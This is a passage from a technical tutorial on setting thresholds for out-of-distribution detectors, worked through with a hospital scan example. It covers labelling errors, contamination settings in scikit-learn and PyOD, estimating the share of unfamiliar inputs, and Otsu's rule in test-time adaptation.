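Even a small rate of labelling errors matters because ID inputs are so common. Suppose that doctors label 10,000 random scans, of which 500 are OOD, and mistakenly mark 1% of the ID scans as OOD. Then 95 of the 595 scans marked as OOD, or 16%, are actually ID. These 95 have ordinary ID scores, so many of them lie above any sensible threshold. At a threshold of −0.685, the estimated false acceptance rate would be 16%, although the true rate is 5%. Setting the threshold at the highest score among 59 scans marked as OOD would reject about 90% of ID inputs. A second doctor could remove most of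 the false labels by rereading only the 595 scans marked as OOD. If the second doctor made errors independently at the same rate, about one false label would remain.

The opposite mistake, marking an OOD scan as ID, is more dangerous. If doctors miss OOD scans at random, the hospital merely gets fewer OOD labels. But both the detector and the doctor are likely to miss an unfamiliar disease that resembles a familiar one. Suppose doctors miss half of the OOD scans that score above the threshold and none of those below it. A true false acceptance rate of 5% then looks like 2.6%, and a hospital that lowered its threshold until the estimate reached 5% would accept 9.5% of OOD scans. The hospital could find these errors by rereading a random sample of the scans marked as ID, or from later diagnoses based on other tests. Rereading the scans marked as OOD would not find them.

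Doctors can also disagree because the definition of OOD is unclear. Suppose 3% of the stream consists of scans from a new scanner that show familiar diagnoses but score 0.5 lower than other ID scans, and another 5% is truly OOD. A doctor who counts the new scanner's images as OOD will measure a false acceptance rate of 25% at a threshold of −0.685, while a colleague who goes by diagnosis will get 5%. If doctors are asked for a diagnosis instead, as in CHILD, they don't have to interpret the term. However, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such labels do not distinguish covariate-shifted inputs from ordinary ID ones. The hospital also still needs a rule for mixed cases, such as a patient with both Alzheimer's disease and a stroke.

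Even perfect labels describe only the OOD inputs in the sample. A disease that makes up 1% of OOD scans has a 55% chance of being missing from 59 labelled OOD scans, but less than a 1% chance of being missing from 500. Limiting the average acceptance rate for OOD scans also doesn't limit the rate for each disease. If a disease makes up 3% of OOD scans and its scores have the same distribution as ID scores, a threshold of −0.685 accepts 75% of its cases but adds only about two percentage points to the average.

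Kinds of OOD input that first appear after the labelling are harder to handle, and Vishwakarma and colleagues give this as their reason for not relying on a fixed sample collected beforehand. Continued random checks will eventually find them, but slowly when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 scans a week, of which 50 are OOD, and checks 20% of the accepted ones. If the average OOD score rises from −2.33 to −1.5, a threshold of −0.685 will accept 21% of OOD scans instead of 5%. The checks would then find about two accepted OOD scans a week, up from one every two weeks.

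## Rejecting an expected share of inputs

A hospital that has labelled no scans may still have a rough idea of what share will be out-of-distribution (OOD). The expected-proportion rule sets the threshold to reject that share. If the hospital expects 5% of its scans to be OOD, it rejects the 5% with the lowest scores. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, treat this as the standard way to turn anomaly scores into decisions, but say the field lacks good methods for estimating the share.

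### The procedure

Write ρ for the share the operator assumes, which may differ from the true OOD share π. The steps are:

1. Collect a batch of n inputs from the stream.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply n by ρ and round to a whole number, m.
4. Reject the m inputs with the lowest scores.

The operator can repeat this for every batch, or keep the m-th lowest score as a fixed threshold for later inputs. If the operator repeats it, the number of rejections per batch is the same however many OOD inputs the batch contains. With ρ at 5% and batches of 20 scans, the rule rejects exactly one scan per batch. If π is also 5%, 36% of batches contain no OOD scan and 26% contain two or more, so the rule makes a mistake in most batches even if the score separates ID from OOD perfectly. In large batches this variation matters less, and the threshold is close to the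 value of t that solves F_stream(t) = ρ.

The table applies the rule to the running example with ρ = 5%. The last two columns count errors per 1,000 scans.

| True OOD share | Threshold | OOD inputs caught | Rejections that are right | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.64 | none to catch | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | −1.72 | 73% | 15% | 43 | 3 |
| 5% | −2.05 | 61% | 61% | 19 | 19 |
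| 10% | −2.48 | 44% | 88% | 6 | 56 |
| 20% | −3.02 | 24% | 98% | 1 | 151 |

When no OOD scans arrive, the rule still rejects 50 scans, all wrongly. When 20% of scans are OOD, it accepts about 75% of the OOD scans. The rule becomes more lenient as OOD scans become more common, because they fill the bottom 5% of the batch by themselves and so lower the threshold.

### What a correct share achieves

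In the 5% row, the two errors are equally numerous. This follows from counting. The rejected inputs are the OOD inputs caught plus the false rejections, and all OOD inputs are those caught plus the false acceptances. Subtracting one from the other gives, as shares of the stream,

false rejections − false acceptances = ρ − π

When the rejected share ρ equals the OOD share π, the left side is zero and the two kinds of error are equal in number, whatever the quality of the score. The number of errors depends on the score and on π. In the running example, this setting catches 42% of OOD inputs if they make up 1% of the stream, 61% at 5% and 77% at 20%. With π at 5%, a random score would produce about 47 errors of each kind per 1,000 inputs.

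The error rates also differ, even though the counts are equal. The 19 false rejections are 2% of the ID scans, while the 19 false acceptances are 39% of the OOD scans.

Even if the expected OOD share is correct, rejecting that share of inputs may not minimize harm. For an OOD share of 5%, the cost rule gives −2.05 as the best threshold only if a false acceptance is about 2.4 times as harmful as a false rejection. If it is 20 times as harmful, the best threshold is −1.14, which rejects 16.5% of the stream. A hospital that weighs the harms this way should reject more than three times as many scans as it believes to be OOD.

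Published results for anomaly detectors often assume the true share of anomalies is known, without drawing attention to it. In *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022) found three papers that set the threshold from the true proportion of anomalies in the test set, and another that searched for the threshold with the best result. They recommend the second approach for comparing methods fairly. Both approaches use test labels, which an operator doesn't have. The true proportion also varies too much to guess, from 2.5% to 48% in the five datasets they tested.

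### Contamination settings in software

Anomaly-detection libraries offer this rule through a setting called "contamination". In the Python library scikit-learn, the setting is part of the isolation forest, a detector that scores an input by how few random splits of the data are needed to isolate it. According to scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* documentation, a value above 0 and up to 0.5 sets the threshold so that it marks that share of the training data as outliers. The default was 0.1 until version 0.22 replaced it with "auto", which puts the threshold at a fixed score of −0.5. With "auto", the share of inputs rejected depends on their scores and is not set in advance.

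PyOD, an outlier-detection library, still sets the expected share of outliers, called contamination, to 10% by default. Its *API CheatSheet* gives this default for the base class of all its detectors, and *Tabular Detectors* repeats it for individual methods. The quick-start example for PyOD, now in version 3, creates an isolation forest without setting contamination. A user who copies it and requests labels will get a tenth of the training data labeled as outliers, whatever the data contain. Contamination must be greater than zero, so users can't specify that the data contain no outliers.

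Both libraries apply the share to the data used to fit the detector, and this can turn the setting into a different rule. Suppose a hospital fits a detector to confirmed ID scans and leaves contamination at 0.1. The threshold then cuts off the lowest 10% of ID scores, which is the ID quantile rule with a target of 10%. In the running example it is −1.28 and accepts 15% of OOD inputs. If the hospital instead fits the detector to a stream with 5% OOD scans, the same setting gives a threshold of −1.52, which rejects 6% of ID inputs and accepts 21% of OOD inputs. (This assumes that the scores themselves stay the same, although a detector fitted to contaminated data would usually score somewhat differently.)

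### A belief about the stream or a budget for review

ρ can also express how much work doctors can take on. If they have time for 50 extra scans in every 1,000, rejecting the lowest-scoring 5% uses that time on the most suspicious scans. This choice of ρ doesn't depend on π, so it isn't wrong if π turns out to be 20%. The hospital still accepts 151 OOD scans in that case, because it has too few doctors to review more.

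The hospital can check whether its budget is the right size by looking at the scans that score just above the threshold, which doctors would read next if they had more time. In the running example, such a scan is OOD with a probability of 95% if π is 20%, 29% if π is 5% and 3.5% if π is 1%. If a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful as a false rejection, reading a scan is worthwhile when this probability exceeds 4.8%. The hospitals where π is 5% or 20% therefore need more reading time. The hospital where π is 1% should leave part of its budget unused and send only about 39 scans per 1,000 to a doctor.

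Rejecting the lowest-scoring fraction ρ of each batch keeps the workload constant, while a fixed threshold lets it rise when many low-scoring scans arrive. In either case, if a hospital set ρ to 5% because of staffing, its 5% rejection rate is not evidence that 5% of its scans are OOD.

### Taking the share from an audit or a similar site

If ρ is meant as a belief, a past audit is the most direct source. Suppose doctors once checked 1,000 random scans and found 50 that fitted neither diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for π then runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. If the true share is 5%, setting ρ to the lower end would catch 52% of OOD scans, and setting it to the upper end would catch 69%. If the audit also recorded the detector's scores, the 50 OOD scans could help set the threshold directly. The expected-proportion rule suits audits without scores, such as a review of patient records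 from before the hospital had a detector.

An audit may become outdated as the stream changes. Franc and colleagues prefer to fix the share of ID inputs accepted rather than the share of all inputs accepted, partly because π is unknown and often changes over time.

A hospital might also borrow the share from a similar hospital that has measured it. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis (2022), in *Transferring the Contamination Factor between Anomaly Detection Domains by Shape Similarity*, propose a method called TRADE that adjusts the borrowed figure. It assumes that normal inputs produce scores with the same shape of distribution at both sites, even if the scale differs. In terms of hospitals, it works as follows:

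1. Fit the same kind of detector separately at each hospital and score its scans.
2. At the first hospital, remove the known OOD share from the suspicious end of the scores. The rest serve as its normal scores.
3. At the second hospital, try different cut-offs and rescale the scores that remain after each one. Choose the cut-off that makes them most similar in shape to the first hospital's normal scores.
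4. Take the share of scans beyond that cut-off as the second hospital's OOD share.

The researchers tested this on 206 pairs of datasets covering water use in shops, ice on wind turbine blades and network traffic from internet-connected devices. They averaged the estimates of nine detectors, giving more weight to those with a closer match.

| Method | Average error in the share, in percentage points |
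|---|---|
| TRADE | 6.0 |
| Reuse the first site's share | 7.5 |
| Otsu's rule on the second site's scores | 13.7 |

TRADE beat simple reuse in 139 pairs and lost in 63. The test put simple reuse at a disadvantage, because in the 72 pairs of network datasets the researchers set the second site's share to 1% and the first site's to between 3% and 25%. Otsu's rule did better than TRADE when the two sites' shares differed most.

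An average error of 6 points is also large for a hospital where 5% of scans are OOD. With an estimate of 11%, doctors would receive 110 of every 1,000 scans, about 40 of them OOD, and with an estimate near zero they would receive hardly any. Overlapping scores are also a problem in principle, because some OOD scans remain among those treated as normal even when the threshold is correct. In the running example, they make up 2% of accepted scans at a hospital with a 5% share and almost 6% at one with a 20% share, so the two "normal" distributions differ in shape even if the ID scans are identical. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis expect such ranking errors to be similar at both sites, which is more plausible when the shares are similar too.

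### Estimating the share from unlabelled scores alone

A hospital without an audit or a suitable neighbour has only its own unlabelled scans. For this case, Perini, Bürkner and Klami developed γGMM, which returns a probability distribution for the share rather than a single number. It has four steps:

1. Score every input with several detectors, ten in their main tests, so that each input becomes a point with ten coordinates. Put all the scores on a common scale.
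2. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to these points. The method doesn't fix the number of components in advance, and it assumes that each contains only normal inputs or only anomalies.
3. Order the components from most to least anomalous, favouring those with high average anomaly scores and little spread. Estimate the probability that only the first is anomalous, only the first two, and so on.
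4. Combine these probabilities with the sizes of the components to get a distribution for the share.

The third step requires more than the data, because the scores don't show where anomalies end. The user must also estimate the probability that there are no anomalies and the probability that they exceed 15% of the data. Both default to 1%. γGMM also rules out shares above 25%, so a hospital that receives 30% OOD scans could not learn this from the method.

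The researchers compared the average of γGMM's distribution with 21 ways of setting a threshold directly, each of which implies a share. They used 20 benchmark datasets and two from wind turbines. γGMM had the smallest average error, 2.6 percentage points. The modified Thompson tau test, a statistical outlier test, came second with 3.3 points, and a method based on quasi-Monte Carlo discrepancy, a measure of how unevenly points are spread, came third with 3.6. γGMM's lead over the Thompson test was modest. It had an average rank of 2.13 and came first on eight datasets, while the Thompson test had an average rank of 2.30 and came first on six.

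The uncertainty estimates were more impressive. Intervals from γGMM's distribution contained the true share about as often as they should, and were never off by more than 10 percentage points. A hospital more worried about false acceptances than extra work could reject the share at the upper end of the interval.

The practical benefit is harder to judge. The researchers measured the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Using γGMM's estimate instead of the true share lowered F1 by 12% on average, compared with 13% for the next best method, and the results varied widely between datasets. In a quarter of cases the estimate gave a better F1 than the true share, because the detectors ranked some inputs wrongly. An error of 2.6 percentage points also matters more when anomalies are rare. In the running example with π at 5%, a threshold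 based on an estimate of 2.4% catches 39% of OOD inputs, and one based on an estimate of 7.6% catches 73%.

PyThresh is a software package intended to replace the user's guess at the contamination level. Its developers' later comparison, *Benchmarks*, tests its methods on 16 datasets with six detectors and includes two baselines that the γGMM study lacked: a fixed share of 10% and a random share between 1% and 20%. Many methods beat the random share, but that is a weak baseline. MIXMOD, which fits mixtures of distributions, did best on average. CLF was the most consistent, although it ranked 18th of 22 for accuracy in the γGMM study. The two comparisons used different datasets and measures, and the developers have since changed some default settings, so neither ranking is a reliable basis for choosing a method for a new stream.

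PyThresh also reports that most of its methods overestimate the share. A hospital that considers false acceptances 20 times as harmful might benefit from this, since its best threshold rejects far more than the true share. But the benefit would be accidental, and the size of the overestimate varies with the data and the detector.

### Estimating the share with a clean ID sample

A sample of confirmed ID inputs makes the problem much easier, because the operator can compare it with the stream. For any range of scores A, let P_ID(A), P_OOD(A) and P_stream(A) be the shares of ID, OOD and stream inputs that fall in it. The relation given earlier for densities also holds for these shares:

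P_stream(A) / P_ID(A) = (1 − π) + π P_OOD(A) / P_ID(A)

If no OOD inputs score in A, the last term is zero and the ratio equals 1 − π. High scores are a natural choice for A. In the running example with π at 20%, 15.87% of ID inputs score above 1, but only 0.04% of OOD inputs do. In the stream, 12.70% of inputs score above 1, so the ratio is 0.8005 and the estimate of π is 19.95%.

The last term can't be negative, so OOD inputs in A can only make the estimate too low. A stricter range contains fewer OOD inputs but also fewer inputs overall, which makes the estimate noisier. The table shows this tradeoff for samples of 10,000 ID inputs and 10,000 stream inputs.

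| Range of scores | Ratio | Estimate of π | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| above −1 | 0.822 | 17.8% | 0.7 |
| above 0 | 0.804 | 19.6% | 1.3 |
| above 1 | 0.801 | 19.9% | 2.8 |
| above 2 | 0.800 | 20.0% | 7.9 |

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, choose the range automatically. Their setting is positive-unlabelled learning, in which a researcher has examples of one class (the "positives", which correspond to ID inputs here) and an unlabelled mixture. Their method, best bin estimation, calculates the ratio above every possible cut-off, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the cut-off where the total is smallest. The margin is proportional to 1/P_ID(A), which makes the method less likely to choose ranges with few ID inputs. The estimate is the ratio at the chosen cut-off, without the margin. In the running example,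 with 10,000 inputs in each sample, 90% confidence and no sampling noise, the cut-off is close to −0.5 and the estimate of π is about 19%. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses best bin estimation to estimate the share of positives in its unlabelled data.

Statisticians had faced a similar problem in multiple testing, where they estimate how many of a large set of null hypotheses are true. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) uses a classifier to reduce each input to a single number, then applies methods from multiple testing. The conformal p-values described earlier show the connection. OOD inputs rarely get high p-values, so the number of high ones in the stream indicates how many ID inputs it contains.

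### When the data determine the share

The ratio method needs a range of scores that contains ID inputs and no OOD inputs, which Garg and colleagues call a pure positive bin. If such a range exists, their estimate converges to the true share, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as both samples grow. If the best range, A, still contains some OOD inputs, collecting more data does not remove an error of π P_OOD(A)/P_ID(A).

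*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows why some such condition is unavoidable. If a stream has 20% OOD inputs and an eighth of its ID inputs are relabelled as OOD, the OOD share rises to 30%, and a third of those "OOD" inputs look exactly like ID data. The stream's distribution hasn't changed. Relabelling other fractions of the ID inputs gives any share from 20% to 100%, so even unlimited unlabelled data can't identify the true share. The paper therefore defines π as the smallest share that explains the difference between the stream and the ID data. This equals the true share only if the OOD distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the ID distribution.

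If an operator uses a single score, the condition has to hold for the scores. An OOD scan may look nothing like an ID scan and still receive the same score. If a tenth of the OOD scans score exactly like ID scans and π is 20%, the ratio can never fall below 0.82, and the estimate will exceed 18% only through sampling error. The surgical classifier described earlier, which was more confident on an unfamiliar operation, may have no pure range. Garg and colleagues reduce this risk by training a new classifier to tell the ID sample from the stream and using its output as the score.

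Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, the data can provide a lower confidence bound on π but no useful upper bound. There can be strong evidence that a stream contains OOD inputs, but the data can't rule them out, since they might be almost indistinguishable from ID inputs.

### Error rates without labels

Once the operator has an estimate of π, subtracting the ID part of the stream leaves the OOD part. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, rearrange the mixture equation to get

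F_OOD(t) = (F_stream(t) − (1 − π) F_ID(t)) / π

The false acceptance rate at any threshold follows from this. With π at 20%, the rule at −1.645 rejects 19.1% of the stream. Rejected ID inputs make up 4% of the stream, so rejected OOD inputs make up the other 15.1%. Since OOD inputs are 20% of the stream, the rule catches about 75% of them and accepts about 25%. The hospital can calculate this without labelling any stream inputs.

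This is a better use of π than rejecting that share of the stream. The hospital can choose a limit on the false acceptance rate, or weigh both error rates by how serious each kind of error is. Liu and colleagues point out that the resulting threshold also remains valid if π later changes, provided the distribution of OOD inputs stays the same.

The calculation is very sensitive to π, however. Suppose the true share is 20% and the hospital wants to accept 5% of OOD inputs. With unlimited data but a slightly wrong share, it would get:

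| Assumed share | Threshold | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs actually accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | −1.22 | 11% | 13% |
| 20% | −0.685 | 25% | 5% |
| 22% | 0.08 | 53% | 0.8% |

Liu and colleagues saw the same effect on six real datasets. When they overstated the share by at most one percentage point, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points, but the false rejection rate rose by 1 to 34 points.

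Overestimating the share wastes work, but underestimating it breaks the limit on false acceptances. Liu and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the operator uses an upper bound on π, provided that OOD inputs tend to look more anomalous than ID inputs. They hoped such a bound could be estimated from data, but an earlier theorem by Blanchard and colleagues shows that this is impossible without further assumptions. In the ratio method, for instance, OOD inputs in the chosen range lower the estimate of π, which risks breaking the limit. An operator who wants a guarantee must therefore justify the upper bound from outside knowledge or a labelled sample. Liu and colleagues give the example of a survey of freshwater insects, where biologists may know roughly what share of specimens belongs to unfamiliar species.

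### Why rare OOD inputs need so much data

Dividing by π also magnifies sampling error. An error of half a percentage point in F_stream becomes an error of 2.5 points in F_OOD if π is 20%, and 50 points if π is 1%. The table gives the standard error of the estimated false acceptance rate at a threshold of −0.685, where the true rate is 5%. These figures are for samples of 10,000 inputs each and apply when the operator knows π exactly. The last column gives the size of each sample that Liu's theorem requires for an error of at most 5 points at every threshold with 95% confidence.

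| OOD share | Standard error, in percentage points | Inputs the theorem requires in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 71,000 |
| 5% | 12 | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 61 | 35 million |

With π at 5%, labelling the same 10,000 stream inputs would reveal about 500 OOD inputs and reduce the standard error from 12 points to 1. Unlabelled scans are easy to collect, but to match that precision without labelling, the hospital would need roughly 150 times as many of them and an equally large sample of confirmed ID scans.

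The procedure does better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated data, giving it the correct share of OOD inputs and a target of catching 98% of them. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, it caught 97.7% on average when the share was 20%, and 93% when the share was 1%. With only 100 inputs in each sample and a share of 1%, it caught 71%. At that share, a sample of 100 contains one OOD input on average, so the procedure has almost no OOD data to estimate from.

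Sampling noise can make the estimate of F_OOD negative, or make it fall where it should rise. Liu and colleagues tried correcting both errors, but this didn't help overall. In the simulation with 10,000 inputs and a 1% share, the correction raised the detection rate from 93% to 98% but also raised the false rejection rate from about 7% to 52%.

### When a change in the ID data looks like OOD inputs

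The subtraction counts any part of the stream's score distribution that doesn't match the ID sample as OOD. The method therefore assumes that ID inputs in the stream have the same score distribution as the clean sample. Garg and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that any change is a label shift. Their setting has a single known class. With several known classes, label shift among them can distort the estimate, because some classes score lower than others.

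Covariate shift violates the assumption. Suppose a new scanner lowers every ID score by 0.5 and none of the scans are OOD. Then 6.7% of scans score above 1, compared with 15.9% of the clean sample, so the ratio is 0.42 and the estimated OOD share is 58%. An operator would probably distrust that figure. But if the new scanner produces only a tenth of the scans, the estimate is 5.8%, which looks plausible.

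The subtraction then produces a score distribution for these imaginary OOD inputs. It is close to the ID distribution because the inputs are actually ID scans with slightly lower scores. A hospital trying to limit false acceptances to 5% would raise its threshold to about 0.5 and reject 71% of its scans, even though every scan belonged to a class the classifier was trained on.

An upward shift in ID scores hides real OOD inputs by lowering their estimated share. If ID scores rise by 0.5 and π is 20%, the stream has more scans above 1 than the clean sample does, and the estimated share is negative. A negative estimate is clearly wrong, but a smaller rise would give a positive estimate that is too low, which is harder to notice. As with the ID quantile rule, a fresh sample of confirmed ID scans from the current conditions corrects errors in either direction.

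## Splitting the observed scores into two groups

A hospital with no clean ID sample, no labels and no estimate of its OOD share can still plot the scores of recent scans and look for two humps. If OOD scans form the lower hump, the threshold belongs in the dip between the two humps. Otsu's rule, originally devised to separate dark and light pixels in an image, automates this search and has no settings to choose. It works well when the two groups are far apart and similar in size. When OOD inputs are rare, it puts the threshold in the middle of the ID scores, and when there are none, it still rejects about half of all inputs.

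### How the rule chooses a threshold

A threshold t divides the scores into a low group and a high group. Let ω₀, μ₀ and σ₀² be the low group's share of all scores, its mean and its variance, and let ω₁, μ₁ and σ₁² be the same for the high group. Otsu's rule picks the t that minimises

ω₀σ₀² + ω₁σ₁²

This is the average squared distance between a score and the mean of its own group. The variance of all the scores together equals this quantity plus the variance between the groups, which is ω₀(μ₀ − μ)² + ω₁(μ₁ − μ)², where μ is the overall mean. Since μ = ω₀μ₀ + ω₁μ₁, the low mean lies ω₁(μ₁ − μ₀) below μ and the high mean lies ω₀(μ₁ − μ₀) above it. Substituting these distances gives

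between-group variance = ω₀ω₁(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The total variance does not depend on t, so the threshold that minimizes the variance within the groups also maximizes the variance between them. The variance between groups is easier to compute. With n different scores, a program sorts them, computes this variance at each of the n − 1 places where it can cut the list, and keeps the cut with the largest value.

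Suppose a detector gives six scans the scores −5, −4, −1, 0, 1 and 3.

| Low group | Low mean | High mean | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −0.2 | 4.47 | 3.20 |
| −5, −4 | −4.5 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 6.13 |
| −5, −4, −1 | −3.33 | 1.33 | 2.22 | 5.44 |
| −5, −4, −1, 0 | −2.5 | 2 | 3.17 | 4.50 |
| −5, −4, −1, 0, 1 | −1.8 | 3 | 4.47 | 3.20 |

The second row gives the best split, so the rule rejects the scans that scored −5 and −4. Any threshold from −4 to just below −1 gives this split, including −1.875, the point midway between the two group means.

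With a continuous distribution of scores, the best threshold always lies midway between the means:

t = (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2

If a score just above t were closer to the low group's mean, moving it into the low group would reduce the total squared distance, so t could not be the best threshold. The same argument applies to a score just below t. K-means clustering with two groups also divides scores on a line by assigning each one to the group with the nearer mean.

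### Why rare OOD inputs push the threshold up

In the running example with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the two group means are −2.45 and 0.12. The threshold midway between them is −1.17, and both error rates are about 12%. No other threshold gives fewer errors on this stream. The next table uses the same score distributions and varies only the OOD share. Its last column shows the threshold with the fewest errors, which is the best one if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

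| OOD share | Otsu's threshold | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted | Threshold with the fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.17 | 12% | 12% | −1.17 |
| 20% | −0.78 | 22% | 6% | −1.76 |
| 10% | −0.44 | 33% | 3% | −2.11 |
| 5% | −0.22 | 41% | 2% | −2.43 |
| 1% | −0.04 | 48% | 1% | −3.14 |
| 0% | 0 | 50% | none arrive | accept everything |

As OOD inputs become rarer, Otsu's threshold rises, while the best threshold falls. At a hospital where 5% of scans are OOD, using Otsu's threshold sends doctors about 441 of every 1,000 scans, and 392 of those are ordinary. By the cost rule, that threshold is right only if a false acceptance does about 170 times as much harm as a false rejection.

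The between-group variance explains the movement. If 5% of the inputs were OOD and the rule could separate them exactly, the between-group variance would be 0.05 × 0.95 × 2.33², or 0.26. Cutting a normal ID distribution in half gives two groups whose means are 1.6 apart, for a between-group variance of 0.25 × 1.6², or 0.64. Dividing the ID inputs therefore scores much better than separating out the few OOD ones.

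Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2024), in *ProSub*, a method for learning from partly labelled data, describe Otsu's rule as inherently assuming equal shares of ID and OOD data. The group-size weights in its formula don't remove this assumption, because they only make every score count equally. As the shares become unequal, the cost rule moves its threshold towards the rarer group, but Otsu's rule makes no such correction. When ID inputs are rare, it sets the threshold too far towards the OOD group. With 95% OOD inputs, it accepts 41% of the OOD inputs.

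A better detector does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the means are 4 apart, as in the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.998. With 5% OOD inputs, Otsu's threshold is −0.61, which rejects 27% of ID inputs. If the means are 5 apart, the threshold drops to about −2.3 and rejects only 1% of ID inputs. When OOD inputs make up 1% of the stream, the means must be about 9 apart before the threshold falls in the gap between the two groups.

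### Use in test-time adaptation

Much of the recent use of this idea is in test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting itself to unlabelled inputs, for instance to cope with covariate shift. OOD inputs can spoil the adjustment, so many methods first split each batch and learn only from the part that looks ID. A split that is good enough for adaptation may still be too strict for rejection, because leaving an ID input out of an update does little harm if many others remain, whereas sending an ID scan to a doctor takes up the doctor's time.

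*On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses one split for both purposes. Its method, OWTTT, scores an input by how little it resembles the nearest class prototype, the average internal representation of a class. On the paper's test data, the distribution of these scores had two peaks. OWTTT stores recent scores and tries every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

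The criterion they print differs from Otsu's. It adds the two variances without weighting them by group size:

σ₀² + σ₁²

This makes no difference in the running example when ID and OOD inputs are equally common. With 5% OOD inputs, it raises the threshold from −0.22 to 0.09, so the system rejects 54% of ID inputs instead of 41%. With the means 4 apart, the unweighted sum has two almost equally low points, one near 0.6, which rejects 73% of ID inputs, and one near −3.75, which accepts 40% of OOD inputs. Chance differences between batches could make the threshold jump from one point to the other.

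The printed formula is also odd because its outer sums run over all the scores, not just those in each group. Taken literally, it favours groups of nearly equal size, and in the 5% case it rejects 48% of ID inputs. This may be a misprint of Otsu's rule, so anyone reusing the method should check the released code before copying the equation.

Cao, Zhong et al. (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, apply the same printed criterion to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They report that the adaptive threshold did better on average across their ID datasets than fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. This comparison favours any adaptive rule, because the scores can have a different range on each dataset and no single threshold suits them all. A quantile of held-out ID scores would be a stronger baseline, since it would also adapt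 to each dataset.

Their experiments also show how errors in the split can grow. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, a fixed CLIP model with the adaptive threshold detected 98% of the OOD images. They then updated the model on the images that the threshold accepted, using Tent, an adaptation method that makes a model's predictions more confident. Detection over the whole stream fell to 53%, but stayed at 97% when they used the true labels to keep OOD images out of the updates. Training on the few OOD images that the threshold accepted had made the model confident about similar images.

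Cao and colleagues therefore leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate detector, AdaND, on the labels from the split. On a stream with no OOD images, this detector learned to classify many ID images as OOD. To prevent this, they add Gaussian noise images to the stream during adaptation, so that the detector always has some true OOD examples.

An operator could use this idea to set the threshold itself, but the result would depend on how the noise scores. Suppose noise images score around −6 in the running example, with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator adds one for every ID scan. Otsu's threshold on this mixture is −3, which rejects only 0.1% of ID inputs but would also accept 75% of the OOD inputs centred on −2.33. Adding noise therefore prevents most false rejections on a clean stream, but the resulting threshold can miss OOD inputs that score closer to ID data than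 the noise does.

*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AdaND's threshold in a method called CoEvo. CoEvo keeps a collection of typical ID and OOD examples and updates it as images arrive. To avoid learning from doubtful cases, it skips images that score close to the threshold δ. It treats a score above δ + γ(1 − δ) as ID and one below δ − γ(1 − δ) as OOD, where γ sets the width of the skipped band. With δ = 0.6 and γ = 0.25, it skips images that score between 0.5 and 0.7.

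Such a band helps if the threshold is roughly right and the nearby cases are the uncertain ones, but it cannot correct a misplaced threshold. In the running example with 5% OOD inputs, if the system ignores scores within 0.5 of Otsu's threshold, it treats scores below −0.72 as confident OOD examples, but 83% of these are ID.

### Tests on unbalanced streams

DART, a method from Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, uses Otsu's rule on every batch. It works as follows:

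1. In the first batch, split the images by their maximum softmax probability and average the internal features of each group. These averages are the ID and OOD prototypes.
2. Score each image in the next batch by its relative distance from the two prototypes.
3. Split these scores with Otsu's rule, discard images unusually far from their prototype, and average the features of the rest.
4. Move the old prototypes part of the way towards the new averages, and continue with the next batch.

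The prototypes can end up swapped, with the "ID" prototype in the middle of the OOD images. Each later split reinforces the mistake. DART checks for this every tenth batch by computing a fresh ID prototype from the softmax scores. If the OOD prototype is less than half as far from this fresh prototype as the current ID prototype is, and also points in a more similar direction, DART swaps the OOD and current ID prototypes. With distorted CIFAR-100 images as ID data, this correction raised the average AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7%.

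The check relies on softmax scores, and it failed when the ID images were heavily distorted and the OOD images only mildly. The AUROC fell below 0.4%, which means DART ranked almost every pair of ID and OOD images in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues suspect that the distorted ID images had lower softmax scores than the OOD ones, which gave the check a wrong reference point. They consider this situation unlikely because images from one place usually share the same weather or lighting. A hospital could still face a similar problem if it used a poor scanner for routine patients and a good one for unusual cases.

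The main tests used 100 ID and 100 OOD images in every batch, the balance that suits Otsu's rule best. With distorted ImageNet photographs as ID data, DART's average AUROC was 89%, compared with 80% for the next best method. In a separate test, the researchers varied the balance, using undistorted ImageNet photographs as ID data and pictures of plants and animals as OOD data:

| OOD share | AUROC, usual start | AUROC, after five balanced batches |
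|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5% | not reported |
| 20% | 93.9% | not reported |
| 10% | 70.3% | 96.2% |
| 5% | not reported | 95.3% |
| 1% | not reported | 89.2% |

The drop between 20% and 10% is abrupt. The balanced start removes most of it, but the researchers also made the prototypes move more slowly in those runs, which may explain some of the improvement. A hospital cannot assemble balanced batches without knowing which scans are OOD, so it would need labelled scans from an earlier period, or stand-ins.

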